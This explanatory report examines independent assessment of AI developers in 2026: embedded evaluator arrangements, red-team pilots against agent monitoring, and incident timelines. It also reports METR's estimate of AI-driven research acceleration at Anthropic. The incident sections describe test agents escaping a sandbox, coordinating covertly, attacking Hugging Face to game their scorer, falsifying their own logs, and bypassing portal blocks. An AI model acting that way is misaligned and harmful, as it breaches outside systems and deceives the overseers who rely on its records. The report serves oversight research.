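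The argument for continuous assessment is that developers change their models and systems quickly. A fixed review has a predictable cost, but it ends on the agreed day even if the evaluators have just found something strange. A flexible review can continue, but it leads to arguments about when the work is finished. Continuous presence leaves no gaps between reviews, but it takes the most staff, and evaluators who share an office with people for a year may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff from the evaluators' own organisation who do not work at the developer review the findings from time to time.

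Where continuous work is not yet possible, one proposal is to combine scheduled reviews with extra ones after major events. A schedule gives the developer time to tidy up. Event-based reviews rely on the developer to report the event, since outsiders often cannot see it. Unannounced visits avoid both problems, but a developer taking part voluntarily may refuse them, and someone has to arrange vetting, laptops and interviews at short notice. Reviews are easiest to arrange when the developer chooses the timing, but it can then pick a time when it expects a good result.

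The terms matter most when evaluators ask for something the developer had not planned to show. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to grant such requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluators that reason. They also suggest that the developer promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Negotiating these terms takes time, and security rules that are too strict can stop an evaluator from investigating an unexpected finding.

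The quarterly reports would cover findings, evidence, uncertainties and recommendations the developer has not yet carried out. The developer could correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own plan, with reasons for anything it declines to do. Charnock and colleagues admit that detailed reports take more work and are more likely to reveal weaknesses to attackers.

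An exit clause would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns that a review took place. This might attract hesitant companies, but developers would be most likely to block the worst findings.

Serious problems can't wait for a quarterly report, so evaluators would take them first to a named employee accountable for the response and then, if necessary, to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reporting to a government would come later, since the prospect could deter developers while participation is voluntary. The paper leaves open how serious a concern must be to go to the board, and evaluators and developers are likely to disagree about that.

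Charnock and colleagues believe the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. They may be right, but they had only two short engagements at AI companies to draw on. Their comparison with banks and nuclear plants is also limited, because inspectors there have legal powers, whereas an AI developer can still refuse access.

### Two pilots on monitoring

METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents to find its weak points. METR (2026) reported several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has fixed some of the weaknesses, one within 24 hours of discovery. The exercise also produced recordings of agents carrying out covert attacks,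 which METR expects to help Anthropic improve its monitoring.

Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. The public got a short post, so outsiders have to take METR's word for how serious the weaknesses were. METR's published account doesn't mention any test of whether alerts reach a person who acts on them.

The pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August and was separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

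METR and Redwood also found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected safeguards in live use, but they had not verified the fixes. They had examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked, so some of their findings may have been out of date by the time the exercise ended.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the three-week exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to reveal independently where it had done so.

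METR had previously obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. This lets readers judge the conclusions without the missing details, although Charnock and colleagues point out that the report does not mark every omission.

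In both pilots, one or two outsiders found new weaknesses within three weeks. So a skilled outsider with access can quickly find problems that the developer's own staff have missed. The pilots don't show how many weaknesses remain, since METR tested only part of Anthropic's monitoring.

### The arrangements of October and November

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

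Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company normally withholds details of model architecture, because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it can share them after an internal review if the matter is important enough. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for the team's METR colleagues to check whether it has grown too close to Anthropic.

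Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR, in the highest, has the most access and the strongest publication rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Soni reported in *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès* that Anthropic's post at first placed SecureBio in the lowest tier and that the company later removed that statement.

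OpenAI divided the work differently. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, it named four assessors, each with its own task. Apollo Research will examine four claims:

- that training did not encourage models to work covertly against OpenAI's intentions;
- that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- that models have not attempted it during internal use;
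- that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo, which had argued that outsiders should review training runs, can now review them itself. Its access includes code, training data, intermediate versions of models, the reasoning that models wrote during training and the rewards they received for it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR assess its monitoring, but they have not settled the scope. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

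A company's own tests can fail badly. Charnock and colleagues mention a reward-seeking Anthropic model that was very willing to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, even though Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not flagged it as severely misaligned.

Goodfire analyzes models during training mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which led Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, to compare the job to contract work.

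| Assessment | People and time | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people, ongoing | About that of internal risk-assessment staff, without customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture | Anthropic has no veto; it can redact narrow categories, and METR can object in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of the August risk report | Material on chemical and biological weapons | Weaker rights than METR's |
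| Accenture at Anthropic | Five-year investment | Model tests, including attempts to make models misbehave | Weaker rights than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Agreed models, training records and monitoring systems; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Samples of intermediate versions, training and test records, monitoring records | Report to follow |
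| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks, with about 8 more planned for early 2027 | Agreed models, alignment tests and their results; approved staff | No public results on models that are only for internal use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers embedded during training | Internal workings of models | Goodfire will publish findings as the work proceeds |

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Many safety researchers criticise OpenAI's new safety programme. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging tool where staff discuss their work. thezvi writes that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices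 and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge.

The critics are right about access. In October, METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI gave METR access to one training run, and acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unflattering. An employee would also face some limits, but would not need a list of approved colleagues.

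The rule on conversations with staff is a bigger problem. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to contradict its documents.

Other objections are weaker. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) But states must also consent to the individual inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear facilities, and people still take those inspections seriously. Mother Jones also treats OpenAI and the assessors' use of the phrase "shared standards" as a sign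 that the assessors aren't independent, but the phrase more likely refers to standards for the whole industry.

Apollo's publication rights are fairly close to METR's at Anthropic, since Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Anthropic gives employee-like access to only one of its evaluators, but OpenAI gives it to none.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro reported that OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The accord calls for independent assessments of safety controls, and four outside reviews plausibly satisfy it. Altman had promised more, and as of November 2026 OpenAI had not kept that promise. It could still do so in later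 phases, and Transluce expects its second assessment to cover how test results influence release decisions.

### Which delays become shorter

Assessors already working inside a company don't have to wait for a contract when something goes wrong, and they know the systems and the people. Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days after Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI announced its agreements 65 days after Altman's. Much of that time presumably went into negotiating terms that nobody had written before. On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published its study of how AI was speeding up the company's research.

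Getting access is only part of the delay. If a serious incident occurred at a company with no assessors inside, and the contract took 33 to 65 days, as these two did, the work 21 days and publication 72, as in the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, the public would wait 126 to 158 days for the findings. An embedded team would save the contracting time, which is roughly a quarter to two fifths of the total, but the public would still wait 93 days. Most of those 93 days go to publication, which embedding does not speed up. This is a rough calculation that combines different cases, and later contracts should go faster than the first ones.

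Analysis may even take longer, because employee-level access gives assessors the volume of documents that many employees would see between them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that a team of six would spend most of its capacity keeping up. This is one vendor's opinion, but a team that must read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing its own tests will have to leave something out.

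Redaction comes next, and evaluators and developers can argue for weeks over whether to remove a detail that matters for judging a risk but would also help a competitor. Part of the wait can be useful, because publishing a weakness before the developer has fixed it helps attackers. Some of the 72 days at OpenAI may have gone into fixing weaknesses.

Quarterly reporting would delay a finding made on a random day by about 45 days on average, even if redaction took no time. Regulators and customers may therefore read about systems that the developer has already replaced.

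When assessors work inside the company, the developer can learn of a problem the day they find it. Embedding therefore shortens the wait more for the company than for anyone else, and the benefit to the public depends on what the company does with the finding. It can fix the weakness at once, as Anthropic did with one that METR found, or it can decide that the repair is too expensive. Assessors can check a fix only if they are still at the company or can come back. The METR team at Anthropic could test a fix the day after it was made. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, and if a fix takes longer than that, Transluce will have to wait until the second assessment to test it.

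## In the incidents of 2026, who noticed first and how long did independent findings take?

In the best-documented AI incident of 2026, the victim noticed first. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July. METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on 26 August, so the assessment lag (from the first public signal to the independent finding) was 41 days.

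The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI never meant to release it, so no pre-release test would have given warning.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The attack grew out of a safety test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and relied on a sealed environment to contain the agents. The agents could install software only through an internal package server, and they got out through that server. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, staff had already seen three signs of trouble there:

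- On 26 May, agents in a training run used the server to reach the internet. Agents had also been leaving each other messages on it for two weeks. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access at around that time.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that nobody needed to stop it.
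- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it.

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

The three signs came 46, 14 and 6 days before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's detection lag (the time until anyone notices a problem) was therefore short, and the delay came between noticing and acting. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that agents were using a message board, or why it mattered, although another team had seen one in May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

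### Two companies find the same attack

Hugging Face detected the agents by Monday 13 July, about two days after they first extracted data from its production systems early on Saturday. It caught them with a system that uses language models to pick out real threats among routine security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend caused some of the delay. The company's later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July.

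On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own agents were still running. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of computers in OpenAI's research environment, which finally set off an alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because the attacker had stolen them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this is how OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

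OpenAI would probably have found the break-in without Hugging Face's disclosure, since the stored passwords pointed to it, but a week later than Hugging Face did. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with the model family involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype.

OpenAI also claims that the monitoring of models' written reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has confirmed this in the published investigation, and the people who received the 27 June alert let the test continue.

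### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood on 29 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

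The investigators read from a set of about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, which included their raw chains of thought. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the prototype, which OpenAI had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

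OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The two sides agreed on seven questions, about the models, their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. Much of what an outsider would want to know lay outside the agreement:

- the messages and the internet access of May;
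- the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs worked;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern.

The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's word on why the company failed to stop them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a LessWrong forum comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a reader objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which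 investigates plane crashes. The objection is fair about the scope, but OpenAI was more generous with data. It twice invited the team back and eventually supplied most of what the team asked for.

### What they found

OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on the prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken in the way the test requires, which left many agents with tasks they could not solve. These agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked.

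The findings of Wijk and colleagues changed the public account of the motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the right answers. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the answer by a forbidden route. Protecting the answers better would therefore not have removed their reason to attack.

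Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% took part anyway. They reasoned that it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help other agents.

In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also falsified the record of some of their own actions. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial of the method, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Assessors who rely on a developer's logs normally worry that the developer has left something out, but these investigators also had to consider whether the agents had rewritten the logs.

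Three people could not read all the material, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to agents running on Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They checked its work by hand where they could and found a number of errors. Its analysis also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was about. They noticed no lies in Sol's work but were not confident that they would have detected any. Their broad findings are more reliable than the individual anecdotes, because several of the main numbers come from searches and samples of the whole dataset, whereas Sol selected and summarised many of the anecdotes.

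### Why it took 41 days

The 41 days break down as follows:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From Hugging Face's disclosure until OpenAI named itself as the source | 16–21 July | 5 |
| Until OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood | 21–29 July | 8 |
| Until the end of the third visit | 29 July–16 August | 18 |
| Until the investigators submitted their full report to OpenAI | 16–19 August | 3 |
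| OpenAI's comments and redactions, final edits and publication | 19–26 August | 7 |

At 41 days, this was much faster than other assessments in 2026, whose contract, work and publication times add up to 126 to 158 days. Most of the difference came from the contract, which took only 8 days, and from publication, which came 10 days after the last visit. The victim had already gone public and OpenAI had admitted responsibility, so OpenAI had a strong reason to hurry. A developer whose incident is still secret has less reason to, so 41 days may be closer to the best case than to the normal one.

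The investigators could have published earlier, since they submitted a first draft on 1 August, 16 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. But they had received the full set of messages late on the second day of their first visit, and they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

When the investigators submitted an expanded draft on 7 August, they suspected that their roughly 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI later put the share at about 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied some 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could check, and these raised coverage to a little over 90%. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified records.

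The extra 25 days were therefore useful to anyone who wanted to know how far to trust the transcripts. They did little harm to containment, because OpenAI had already stopped the prototype on 25 July. The investigation also came early enough to inform OpenAI's technical report, which appeared on the same day and contains its repair plan. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR estimates that a fuller inquiry covering the causes in training and the planned remedies could take weeks or months, and it suggests narrower first investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

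### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia took much longer to come to light. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports the Australian prime minister as saying that on 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a restricted part of the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending, and when the portal blocked its requests, it found a way around the blocks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, it opened non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent reached patient records.

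OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach in August, during a review of its agents' activity that it had begun partly because of Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York about two weeks later, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the announcement on 23 September.

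OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the breach, a delay that Albanese complained about. OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of that time. Depending on the day in August when it noticed, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find the breach and another 10 to 40 days to report it. Even if it had reported the breach immediately, the government would have learned of it more than six weeks after it happened.

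Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the government's own systems never detected the intrusion, and that Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Hugging Face was able to reconstruct an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew of it. If a victim lacks the skills to do this, the breach may be noticeable only in the developer's logs.

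METR and Redwood were at OpenAI in August but were not looking for cases like the Medicare breach. The period they could examine began eight days after it, and whether there was a wider pattern was outside their scope. On 28 July, OpenAI had told the public that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, but it had not yet discovered the Medicare breach. The statement may still be correct, since the Medicare agent did not take over a whole platform.

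The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, is leading the official investigation, which was still under way in late September. If it publishes its findings, the assessment lag will be counted from 23 September.

### The dates side by side

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Google's incident happened during a test of Gemini in May, and the company confirmed it only around 19 September, after a press report. Meta's incident became public on 5 August.

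| Event | Who noticed first | First public signal | Independent finding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | Unclear | 30 July, three to four months after the first breach | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini accesses outside systems in a test, May | Unclear | Press report, which Google confirmed around 19 September, about four months later | Unclear | Unclear |
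| OpenAI's agents reach the internet through the package server, 26 May | An OpenAI team, at around the same time | OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, 71 days later | None from METR and Redwood, whose scope excluded it | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, in August, 44 to 74 days later | 23 September, 97 days after the event | Official investigation still under way in late September | OpenAI notified the government on 10 September |
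| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July, about 2 days later | 16 July | METR and Redwood, 26 August; assessment lag of 41 days | Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July; OpenAI stopped the prototype on 25 July |
| Meta's agents access outside systems | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear | Unclear |

The developer or the victim noticed first in all three cases where the first observer is clear. No assessor was in a position to notice sooner. METR and Redwood were invited into the Hugging Face case after the attack was over, and their earlier work at OpenAI had concerned models and monitoring in general. We therefore can't tell from the table whether an assessor with standing access to the logs would have noticed sooner. Such an assessor might have taken the May messages to someone who could stop the tests, but only after recognising their importance, which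 OpenAI's own responders failed to do.

The table contains only one assessment lag, so it gives no average. It also combines different kinds of delay. For Medicare, OpenAI's failure to notice accounts for more than half of the 84 days, and slow disclosure for the rest. In May, an OpenAI team noticed straight away, but the company did not act decisively until July. The gaps at Anthropic and Google could be either kind, because the first and last dates do not show when the companies found out. A rule requiring developers to report an incident within days of noticing it would shorten only the part of the delay that comes after they notice.

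The lags in the table are also probably shorter than is typical, because the incidents that take longest to notice are the most likely to be missing from it. The cases are not independent of each other either. OpenAI found the Medicare breach partly because Hugging Face had caught the other breach, and without that luck the agent's visit to the portal might still be unknown.

### When tests came first

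Outside testing can be quick when the assessor does not have to reconstruct past events. UK AISI completed 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July and reported on them on 4 and 5 August, about a week after the last run. Assessors who run their own tests decide what to record, so they avoid the weeks that METR and Redwood spent establishing whether their data were complete. But an investigation of real events can turn up behaviour that nobody thought to test for, such as hundreds of agents working together on a message board.

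OpenAI's internal testing of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test that came in time. The model did not reliably stay within the limits of what OpenAI had authorised it to do, so in September the company shelved the public release it had planned for October. However, the finding came from the developer, and outsiders learned of it through the press, as Reuters described in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

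## Which showed first that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, public figures or an inside review?

Public hints that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research appeared months before any independent finding, but they disagreed about the size of the effect, and many came from the company itself. A speed-up in research shows only as a change in a trend, and people can argue for months about whether the trend has changed. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication on 5 November, so the public has a better answer than before but cannot check it.

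METR studied the question because extreme and risky capabilities could emerge suddenly if AI greatly speeds up AI development. When a model helps build its successor, the successor arrives sooner, which leaves less time for testing.

### What METR could see

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff working on it from 12 August to 29 October. It was separate from the embedded team that Anthropic announced in October.

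thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of its data, which includes unreleased models' test scores, the computing power used in training, past gains in the efficiency of training methods, headcount, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

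The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR saw sample tasks, but a mistake in how Anthropic ran its own tests could have carried over into METR's estimate.

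### From test scores to "twice as fast"

The main evidence METR could publish is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI designed the ECI to combine results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Both versions use item response theory, a method that can also compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, it assumes that

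probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (model's ability − task's difficulty))),

where a sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. The calculation looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so the models need not all have taken the same tests.

To measure an acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to scores over time in the earlier period and another in the later period, then divides the second slope by the first. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

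The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only errors in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. METR's other estimates show how much such choices matter:

| Basis of METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices, such as how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
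| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment, including evidence that Anthropic redacted | About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

METR says most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The published benchmark analysis is therefore compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling. Readers have to trust METR's claim that the other evidence supports roughly a doubling.

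The figure of 1.4 is a reason for caution. METR offers two explanations for it: Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were. If the index understated them, part of the apparent speed-up would come from a starting point that was set too low.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025. The staff it interviewed disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

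In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR gave the polls very little weight. Staff had voted with emoji reactions, and someone who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for it to run.

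METR's own team also disagreed. Most people on the project came to believe that the pace of AI progress had doubled, although they would have found a marked acceleration surprising. Research tends to have diminishing returns, and AI progress has depended on increasing amounts of computing power, so other inputs would have to grow very fast to double the pace.

### What outsiders could know before November

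Public test data had already shown an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, showed that progress had sped up compared with a straight line from 2023. This was apparently because reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, arrived in 2024. After that, the best ECI score of any released model kept rising at a roughly steady rate, which Epoch estimated in September 2026 at about 14 points a year.

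In spring 2026, Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Anthropic was starting a new acceleration, and thought it was too early to tell. Frontier developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But revenue can rise because more customers sign up, so it is poor evidence about the pace of research.

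In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its argument left out the important possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR recommended that Anthropic report indicators that would show progress earlier. It still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, and it did not claim that a speed-up had begun.

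Anthropic's own statements became more frequent from June. In a paper that month, it reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR had also read a private version of the August report, which Brinsa compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version left out this doubt, which was the most important one. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that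 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The signals of September and October conflicted:

- On 12 September, Amodei's essay named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern.
- On 17 September, Anthropic published figures according to which Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.
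- On 22 September, the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, but Anthropic saw no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.
- Also in September, Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat.
- The safety report for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

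Public signals came before METR's assessment, by 54 days if the first was Amodei's essay, 49 days if it was the 26% figure, and about five months if it was the June paper. However, a careful reader in late September could have defended any conclusion from no recent change to almost a doubling.

### Why outsiders doubted the company

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the claim, since it would make the company look more valuable to investors. The figures also had weaknesses. Anthropic's own models had rated how much of the research Claude led. Lines of code measure activity, and a researcher can write many of them for an experiment that fails. In May, METR had found that Anthropic's staff survey used too small a sample and coarse questions, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

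Some outsiders had tried to work out what the productivity claims would mean if true. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research judged it very unlikely that AI had the same effect as making all staff work four times as fast. It estimated that such a gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. According to thezvi, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

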